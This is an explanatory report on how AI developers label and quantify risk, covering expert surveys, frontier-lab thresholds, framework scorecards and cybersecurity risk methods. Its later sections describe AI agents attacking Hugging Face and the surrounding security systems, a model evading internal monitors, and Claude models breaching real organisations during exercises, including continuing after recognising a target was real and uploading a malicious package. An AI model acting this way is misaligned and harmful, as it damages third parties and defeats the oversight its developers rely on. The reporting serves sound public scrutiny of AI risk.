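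The fault with 14 expected injuries is the worst, but it is the only one rated "low". A manager who followed the matrix would never fix it first, even though picking at random would select it a third of the time.

Cox still accepted that matrices can be "very useful" when the more likely hazards are also the more severe ones, in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company. He added that the opposite pattern may be common in practice. It seems common in AI, where chatbots constantly make small mistakes and nobody has yet seen a catastrophe.

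Talbot defends the matrix as a quick way to get results from a workshop and to present complicated data, though he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. His defence is reasonable for a meeting that has to sort 40 hazards in an afternoon, provided somebody later calculates the risk from the serious ones. It is much weaker for a published report. If the writer has estimates of probability and harm, readers would learn more from them than from the colour of a cell in the matrix.

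### Asking experts about events that have never happened

For most catastrophic risks, nobody has a base rate, which is a record of how often something has happened before. In their study of company disclosures, Saeri and colleagues add that AI systems change so quickly that even past incidents are an insufficient guide to future harm. Their survey of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous answers and reasons. The process lets a junior researcher with a good argument influence a senior one, and it exposes disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a question.

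The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert might give 10 points to Negligible, 20 to Minor, 30 to Substantial, 25 to Severe and 15 to Catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments kept to their existing practices, and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

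Saeri and colleagues found that, under existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With the extra efforts, all 24 risks were at 5% or more, and five remained above 10%. Those five had the highest average severity under existing practices.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% confidence interval |
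|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The averages are almost identical, but the experts thought catastrophe from dangerous capabilities about two-thirds more likely than catastrophe from false information. Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. Still, anyone who saw only the averages would have no reason to suspect a difference. The average of 3.49 is hard to interpret, because it lies about halfway between two levels and corresponds to no particular number of deaths.

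The chance of catastrophe is also easy to misread because it covers several kinds of harm. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy would each count. If a million deaths and $100 billion in losses were equally bad, each life would be worth $100,000. According to MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey, experts had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. Two experts who both answered 20% might therefore have had different events in mind, such as a pandemic and a financial crash. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have pictured different harms and different ways they could come about.

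The experts may also be too pessimistic. They know a lot about AI risk but have no record as accurate forecasters, and people who worry about a danger are more likely to study it and to volunteer for a survey about it. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 completed the survey. Each person rated only the risks they knew well, which may have been the ones that worried them most. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

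Saeri and colleagues note that in earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records did. Estimates from forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of that gap may come from definitions, since one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a difference of that size could mean 2% instead of 20%.

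It would also be wrong to combine the 18 risks as if they were separate rolls of a die. If each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the risks are probably correlated. A single AI-assisted attack could count as a case of dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive pressure. They did not ask the experts for a combined probability.

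Despite its faults, the survey has advantages over an estimate from a developer's own staff. The panel came from 37 countries, its members gave reasons, and the researchers published their data, so readers can see how widely the experts disagreed. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the survey is more useful as evidence that informed people take these dangers seriously than as a source of percentages for the expected-harm formula.

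## What the risk levels in frontier model reports mean

Most developers give a model or a danger a risk level, such as "Critical" or "low", and few publish a figure for expected harm. Companies use these levels to describe different things, so the levels don't form a single scale. Some describe what a model can do without safeguards. Others describe the risk that remains with safeguards in place, either for one model or for everything the company is running. A company can therefore give a model its highest risk level and still conclude that the model is safe enough to release, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

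### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), High and Critical, describe a model's capability in each of three areas. A High model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model could open a new route with "no ready precedent". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

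| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a new or regulated biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
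| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 for several months |

A High rating in biology means that the model might make it easier for a terrorist with little training to kill people, while a High rating in self-improvement means that it helps OpenAI's researchers get more done, which hurts nobody directly. OpenAI treats a High rating in self-improvement as a sign that it should prepare for Critical, and requires only better security against theft. A model rated High in biology needs that security and also safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical in any category needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

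OpenAI tracks a danger this way only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must also be severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. The dosing chatbot would not meet these conditions, because parents could already find bad medical advice online in 2021. A model with no High rating could therefore still injure children, though OpenAI states that its other safeguards cover harms that don't meet the conditions. It also handles the risk of political persuasion outside this system, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

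The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific dangers that people have already named and learned to measure. OpenAI partly meets this objection with a second list of capabilities that it studies without setting thresholds, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. But a danger that nobody has thought of would be on neither list, so a report with no High ratings would look the same whether or not one existed.

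The 2021 baseline in the first row is a strength because it doesn't rise when competitors release more dangerous models. However, it keeps only the risk label independent of competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review by the nonprofit SaferAI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards by what competitors do.

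### What "Critical" meant for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its Critical rating for Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). On 18 August, it described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have done so (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). By 1 September, it believed that Astra had (*Path to Astra*). A reader who sees "Critical" in a report should therefore check whether the developer has demonstrated the capability or has only failed to rule it out.

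By September the evidence was good. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. All had become public between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra produced a web page that could break out of the browser's protections and run commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

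Working attacks are more convincing than a test score because they show the capability itself, but they don't fully establish the rating. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples mostly concern browsers and one operating system, so the company must have used some judgement or relied on unpublished results. The published results also come from a version with fewer restrictions, meant for approved defenders, which most customers can't use.

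The consequences of the label were less clear in advance. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework told staff to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, pointed out that OpenAI had yet to specify its responses to the Critical thresholds. When a model finally reached one, OpenAI had to work out the response during development:

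- It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.
- It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.
- It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all internal use that involved tools, and required new alignment tests before staff could use the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

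Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework. None of this necessarily broke the rule, which allowed work to resume once suitable safeguards existed. But nobody outside the company could have predicted from the framework in July what a Critical rating would lead to in August.

OpenAI then judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That judgement is about residual risk, while the "Critical" rating is about capability. A reader who saw only the rating might think OpenAI had released a model it considered intolerably dangerous, but without the rating they might miss how much now depends on the safeguards working.

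The evidence for the second judgement is weaker. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

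1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's filters and avoid losing the account, so the true chance could be far lower. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for all the layers together or said what chance of severe harm it considers small enough.

Astra also did well in a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while Sol tried to in 56% of runs instead of solving its assigned task. In the system card, though, OpenAI reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. It is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that a lack of observed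 failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In a different simulation, AISI found that Astra attacked outside software more often than Sol did, which is a good reason to take that caution seriously.

A high rating also has drawbacks for other people. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own security flaws. If a hospital can't get that help and criminals find the flaw first, the precaution could harm patients. Rating every model as Critical therefore wouldn't make everyone safer.

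The risk level doesn't determine whether a company releases a model, either. OpenAI released Astra at its highest risk level but held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By then, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. To understand why one model passed and another didn't, a reader needs the findings of those reviews more than the risk level.

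### Anthropic's thresholds and its overall judgements

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. CB-2 covers models that could help with novel weapons capable of far more damage.

The pair resembles OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology, but they don't match exactly. Suppose a model could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated virus with no human help. OpenAI would rate it Critical, because its definition covers regulated threats as well as new ones, but the model wouldn't cross CB-2, because the virus isn't novel. So one company's model could reach that company's top threshold while an equally capable model from the other company doesn't.

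Anthropic has changed what happens when a model crosses one of its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, under which a dangerous capability required a numbered level of safeguards. The third level had to make it "highly unlikely" that people misusing the model could get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic hadn't yet defined the fourth level. It also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk.

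Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on the periodic risk reports, so the thresholds are now evidence in a broader argument about overall risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, consider the new version a retreat from earlier pledges to pause, and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse it. A broader argument can account for dangers that a threshold misses, such as several moderate ones that add up, but it also gives the company more room to reach the conclusion it prefers.

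The risk reports contain another kind of level, which describes how much risk remains and can cover several models at once. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Developers don't gain commercially by describing a newer model as riskier, so it is fairly credible that the risk increased.

A reader can't tell from a change from "very low" to "low" how much the risk rose. If "very low" meant a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year and "low" meant one in 1,000, the risk would have risen a hundredfold. If they meant one in 10,000 and one in 8,000, it would hardly have changed. Nor can a reader tell from the labels why the level changed. The newer model might behave worse, or more people might be giving it important work. It might also behave just as well as the old one but be harder to test, so that Anthropic is less sure.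 An engineer would respond differently to each of these, and a reader has to look for the explanation in the argument that accompanies the label.

### Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. The company describes them as points of "heightened risk of severe harm", but Stelling and colleagues found that it defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". Most of these dangers had a single threshold, so readers learned whether a model had reached it but not how far the model had passed it. For misalignment, the company called its levels exploratory and declined to link them to any rule about how much risk it would accept.

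Google DeepMind explained its security requirements better than most. It tied each threshold to a published scale of protection against theft and gave reasons, for example that thieves could use a stolen research model to build more powerful ones. It was vaguer about safeguards against misuse, listing measures it "may" adopt. The company has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use more fully. But the Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which body inside the company can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

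NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and develops models, gives risk a numerical score, defined as "likelihood x severity x observability". Engineers in other industries have long multiplied three similar factors, usually giving higher scores to faults that are harder to notice. Including observability makes sense because a fault that nobody notices can go on hurting people for years.

The product is hard to interpret without the individual scores, because very different harms can have the same product. Suppose a company ranks each factor from 1 to 4, with 4 for the most likely, most severe or least observable harm. A chatbot that often causes mild rashes that nobody traces to it would score 4 × 2 × 4 = 32. A model that often causes fatal accidents that investigators notice fairly quickly would score 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. Multiplying ranks also has more general problems. Stelling and colleagues found no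 apparent link between NVIDIA's scoring and any account of how a disaster might happen, which further limits the formula's usefulness.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses colours for its risk levels. In the framework it published with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025, a yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks a risk the developer shouldn't tolerate. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and control who uses it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. When the laboratory tested leading models that year, none crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology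 and chemistry.

The consequences of a risk level are easier to remember from a colour than from a name like CB-2, but colours also encourage people to compare results that aren't comparable. A yellow result for persuasion means that a model changed people's minds effectively in an experiment, while a yellow result for biology can mean that the testers couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. A company therefore shouldn't add up the yellow results. Yellow results from 2025 are also poor evidence about models released since.

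The table below shows what a reader could recover from each label without the surrounding text.

| Level | Attached to | Likelihood | Severity | Exposure | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | A capability | No | A minimum for the harm in view | No | Mostly the public |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | A capability | No | In outline | No | The public |
| Anthropic's "low" and "very low" | Residual risk | Only combined with severity, in words | Only combined with likelihood | No | Not from the word alone |
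| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | A capability | No | "Severe", undefined | No | Mostly the public |
| NVIDIA's score | A danger | Only if the company gives the factors | Only if the company gives the factors | No | Not from the number alone |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones | A model's result for one danger | No | No | No | Not from the colour alone |

None of the labels includes exposure. For example, to estimate harm from Astra's hacking ability, an analyst would need to know how many criminals could get access to it and how many people depend on the systems they would attack. The labels reflect harm to other people better than a securities filing does, because developers set these thresholds with such harm in mind. However, OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't specify whose economic damage counts.

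### Scoring the frameworks

Frameworks could supply what the labels leave out, so Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria, which they drew up from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The group on risk analysis and evaluation matters most here because it covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures whether it has stayed below that amount.

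| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Anthropic came first overall largely because of its governance, which scored 49%. It was the only company to have documented a role like an executive risk officer. It scored well below OpenAI and Meta on risk analysis, so a high overall score doesn't mean that a company's risk levels are informative.

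Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the industry's best practice on every criterion. It would get 51% overall, compared with the median of 18%, but its scores would range from 75% in governance to only 28% in risk analysis. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by imitating each other, but they would have to invent most of what is missing from their risk analysis or borrow it from other industries.

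No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI defined severe harm, but neither stated at what probability it would consider such an event unacceptable. Cohere, which came last overall, did rate both the likelihood and the severity of various harms, in words from "low" to "very high".

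No company set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, either. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time. Without a pass mark, later results are hard to judge. OpenAI published Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in 2026, but a reader can't tell whether the company would have delayed the release at 85%, or at 60%.

The scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They also gave credit for having a process, even a poor one. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, though the full reasoning behind every score is public. The standard is also deliberately ambitious. Aviation regulators have had decades of accidents to learn from, so a score of 34% is less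 damning for a young industry than it would be on an exam. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since.

The finding about probability is more reliable than the rankings because it depends less on judgement. Reviewers might disagree over whether a vague promise should score 10% or 25%, but they can simply check whether a framework contains a probability.

### Checking the evidence behind a level

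To check whether a model belongs at its risk level, a reader needs the test results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how well the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro described their test results. They compared the reports with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know about tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

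Eight of the 23 criteria in the summary were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. The reports also varied from test to test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind's highest count for any test was 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions could change a reader's mind. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which makes Gemini look better by comparison. The same results suggest quite different levels of concern depending on whether Gemini is compared with earlier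 models or with experts.

OpenAI's report used a version of a virology test that had probably stopped distinguishing between good models. In that version, the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A company that set a threshold using the easier version could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

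None of the three reports specified what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model stayed below a threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. A company could also move the threshold after seeing the results, and nobody outside would notice.

Developers can fairly answer that the science of these tests is young, and that experts may need to weigh many imperfect results together. A rule written beforehand might force them to follow one misleading score. Reed and colleagues accept part of this argument, but reply that a company can publish an indicative set of results that would worry it, and still depart from it later if it explains why. That seems right, because the company could still use its judgement and readers would see when it had done so.

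All three reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving, so their counts shouldn't be used to assess cards from late 2026.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their conduct, and readers can easily mistake its letter grades for ratings of danger. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection, and the institute averaged the results.

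| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The grades show how responsibly the experts think each company behaves, not how dangerous its models are. A careful laboratory that handles a deadly virus can deserve a better grade than a careless one that handles yeast, even though an accident there would be worse. DeepSeek got an F, although it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies. Anthropic got the best grade, although the institute's introduction describes how its Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks for them.

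One of the six areas, "current harms", consists mainly of benchmark results and safeguard tests, along with the companies' records on incidents and military work. The institute acknowledges that this probably understates the real harm and that benchmarks don't capture deaths or AI-related psychosis, among other things. The institute's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C doesn't take into account the attack on Hugging Face in July.

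The institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to assess safety frameworks but had its own experts decide the grades. They gave Anthropic a B−, whereas Stelling and colleagues had given an earlier version of its policy 34%. Part of the gap may come from changes to the policy, but much of it must come from the scales, since a B− means an expert considers the policy fairly good, while 34% measures how close it comes to an ideal. Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but they share too much material for this agreement to count as independent confirmation.

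### Levels or probabilities

Developers have several good reasons to publish risk levels. The first is that they lack the data to estimate probabilities. OpenAI points out that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred, and nobody can count past cases of an AI-assisted epidemic. A company that announced a 0.03% chance of one would appear to have measured a risk it had mostly guessed. Other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats these as an aspiration, because each advance in capability brings new and complex behaviour, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

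Levels also make it clear to staff what they must do. When OpenAI streamlined its framework in 2025, it described High and Critical as two clear thresholds tied to specific commitments. If a model reaches High, the team must add safeguards before release. A rule based on probability would be easier to evade than one based on a demonstrated capability, such as a working attack on a browser. If staff had to add safeguards whenever the chance of disaster exceeded 1%, a team under pressure to launch could lower its estimate to 0.9%.

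Stelling and colleagues reply that a company can't avoid deciding how much risk to accept. If it doesn't state the amount, it still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders have no way to question that choice. With a stated limit, outsiders could also see when a company had quietly lowered its standards. Stelling and colleagues give credit for describing an unacceptable scenario in words, without a precise figure.

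They also doubt that the triggers are as clear as developers suggest. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting measurable capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The Future of Life Institute makes a similar criticism and asks Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. A capability level works well as a trigger because staff can test for it without first predicting how criminals will behave. But when OpenAI states that it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm, it is already making a claim about probability. It could keep the level as the trigger and add a rough probability range to the release decision. A range such as "between one in 100,000 and one in 500 a year" would look embarrassingly wide, but readers would see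 from the width how little anyone knows, which they can't see from "sufficiently minimized". Newspapers might well quote only the worse end, which would worry lawyers, so a company could reasonably show the range to regulators first.

Neither approach would make different companies' levels comparable unless the companies reached some agreement. The Michael Dukakis Institute argues that "Critical" is a threshold on OpenAI's own scale and that OpenAI did the assessing. The institute has an interest in this argument because it is promoting its own registry of AI capabilities, but the mismatch between OpenAI's top level and CB-2 supports the argument.

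InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed shared limits itself. Companies would agree on capability thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass one. OpenAI favours measuring capability by combining perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its own published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Even if they could, a shared perplexity score would only rank models by capability, and each company would still have to estimate how many people its model might hurt.

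## How a report can keep the three apart

A developer that wants to report harm, risk to others and its own possible losses separately can borrow from cybersecurity. When thieves steal a hospital's records, the hospital pays for the investigation and the patients lose their privacy, so security analysts have long had to decide whose losses to count.

### What security analysts already record

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) lists five kinds of impact that a security failure can have: harm to an organisation's operations, its assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. Harm to individuals includes death, identity theft and the loss of personal data. An assessor who works through the list for a hospital therefore has to consider harm to patients as well as to the hospital itself.

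The assessor then gives the event a single level of impact and combines it with likelihood using a grid. An event is High if it could have a severe effect on any of the five. A fault that costs the hospital a fortune in unsent bills and a fault that kills a patient could both be High, and if both were moderately likely, the grid would make each a Moderate risk. Someone who saw only the final table couldn't tell them apart. NIST doesn't prescribe a format for the results, so the assessor can fix this by keeping a separate row for each kind of harm throughout.

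Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) usually expresses risk in money. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The analyst estimates how often a loss event will happen and divides the loss into two parts. Primary loss comes directly from the event, such as the cost of repairing a server. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as a lawsuit. People don't always react, so the analyst also estimates how often they will:

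expected loss a year = events a year × (primary loss + share of events with a reaction × secondary loss)

Suppose the pharmacy company expects thieves to steal its customers' prescriptions once every ten years. Each theft would cost $2 million to investigate and repair, and there is a 50% chance that customers would sue and win $10 million:

0.1 × ($2 million + 0.5 × $10 million) = $700,000 a year.

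The company then changes its terms so that customers can only bring claims one at a time, and the chance of a payout falls to 10%:

0.1 × ($2 million + 0.1 × $10 million) = $300,000 a year.

The company's risk has fallen by more than half, but the thieves are as likely as before to steal the prescriptions, and a woman whose violent husband might learn about her contraceptive pills is no safer.

In the FAIR method, "secondary loss" means a loss to the organisation, not to the people whose data it holds. The FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis* explains that primary and secondary loss differ in "who is causing the loss to you", where "you" means the organisation. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard based on the same method, likewise measures risk from the perspective of whoever "bears the economic loss". A reader could reasonably misunderstand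 the term, because the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Basics* tells analysts to ask "whose loss is it?" and gives the people whose data a company holds as an example of secondary stakeholders. According to the FAIR Institute's *Second Thoughts on Secondary Loss in FAIR*, the O-RT standard even recommends viewing these stakeholders as "secondary threats" once they act against the company's assets, so a patient who sues over her stolen records would count as a threat, as the thief does.

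Safe Security, a software vendor, illustrates secondary loss with the health insurer Anthem, which paid $115 million to settle a lawsuit over the 2015 theft of nearly 80 million records. That is about $1.44 a record, which is the right figure for Anthem's accounts but doesn't measure the harm to a patient who spent weeks undoing a fraud.

FAIR is still a good way to estimate risk to the developer, because it requires the analyst to show where each dollar comes from. An analyst could run it a second time with the patients as the primary stakeholders, and the FAIR Institute allows measures other than money. But a company that does only the usual analysis will have measured only its own losses.

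The Duty of Care Risk Analysis (DoCRA) standard comes closer to what a safety report needs. It draws on American negligence law, in which a court may ask whether a precaution would have been less of a burden than the harm it was likely to prevent. An organisation scores how badly an event could affect its mission, its objectives and its obligations to protect other people. It aims to reduce each risk to a level where nobody would need a remedy, using safeguards no more burdensome than the risk. Under DoCRA, customers' loss of privacy gets its own score, so the pharmacy company couldn't make the risk to them look smaller by making it harder for them to sue.

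The organisation still writes the definitions for each score, so it can set them generously. Worksheets based on the standard also tend to multiply likelihood by the highest impact score, so readers can't tell from the final number whose harm produced it.

| Method | What the analyst enters | What comes out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-30 | Likelihood, and impacts on five groups | One risk level | Which group the level refers to |
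| FAIR | How often losses occur, the organisation's direct losses, and its losses from other people's reactions | Usually an amount of money, as a range | Harm that nobody makes the organisation pay for |
| DoCRA | Likelihood, and scores for mission, objectives and obligations to others | A score to weigh against the burden of a safeguard | Whose harm set the final score |

All three methods deal with what might happen, so a safety report also needs a place for harm that has already happened.

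### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

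- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials (such as passwords and access keys) and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 found instructions that told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner belonging to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
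- An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

### Entry one: harm that occurred

The table shows how much of the harm entry for each group can be filled in from the public record. The baseline is what would have happened if the models had stayed inside the exercise.

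| Affected | What they lost | How much | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the shared name | Filled: credentials, and the confidentiality of live data | Partly filled: several hundred rows, but not whose data it was | Filled: four runs attacked its website |
| Security company | Filled: credentials, and control over who could enter its systems | Blank | Filled: its scanner installed the package |
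| Company the research model attacked | Partly filled: control over who could enter an application | Blank | Filled: the model used well-known techniques |
| Owners of the other 14 systems | Blank | Blank | Partly filled: the package ran, but its effects are unknown |

The last row is easy to miss because Anthropic's headline count is three organisations. Owners of the other systems may have lost nothing, since Anthropic mentions that automated scanners were installing the package, and such scanners are built to run suspicious software. But if one of the 14 was a student's laptop, the student may still not know what happened.

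The most important gap is what the several hundred rows contained. If they were product codes, the company lost some secrecy. If they were customer records, several hundred people may have lost their privacy, and the entry would need another row for those people. Anthropic called the impact here the most serious it had identified, but didn't describe the data.

Even the number of incidents depends on what one counts. The same disclosure covers three incidents, six runs, three breached organisations and 15 systems. AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets* (2026) is a separate entry for the research model's attack, so anyone comparing Anthropic's total with the database's would first have to check that both used the same unit.

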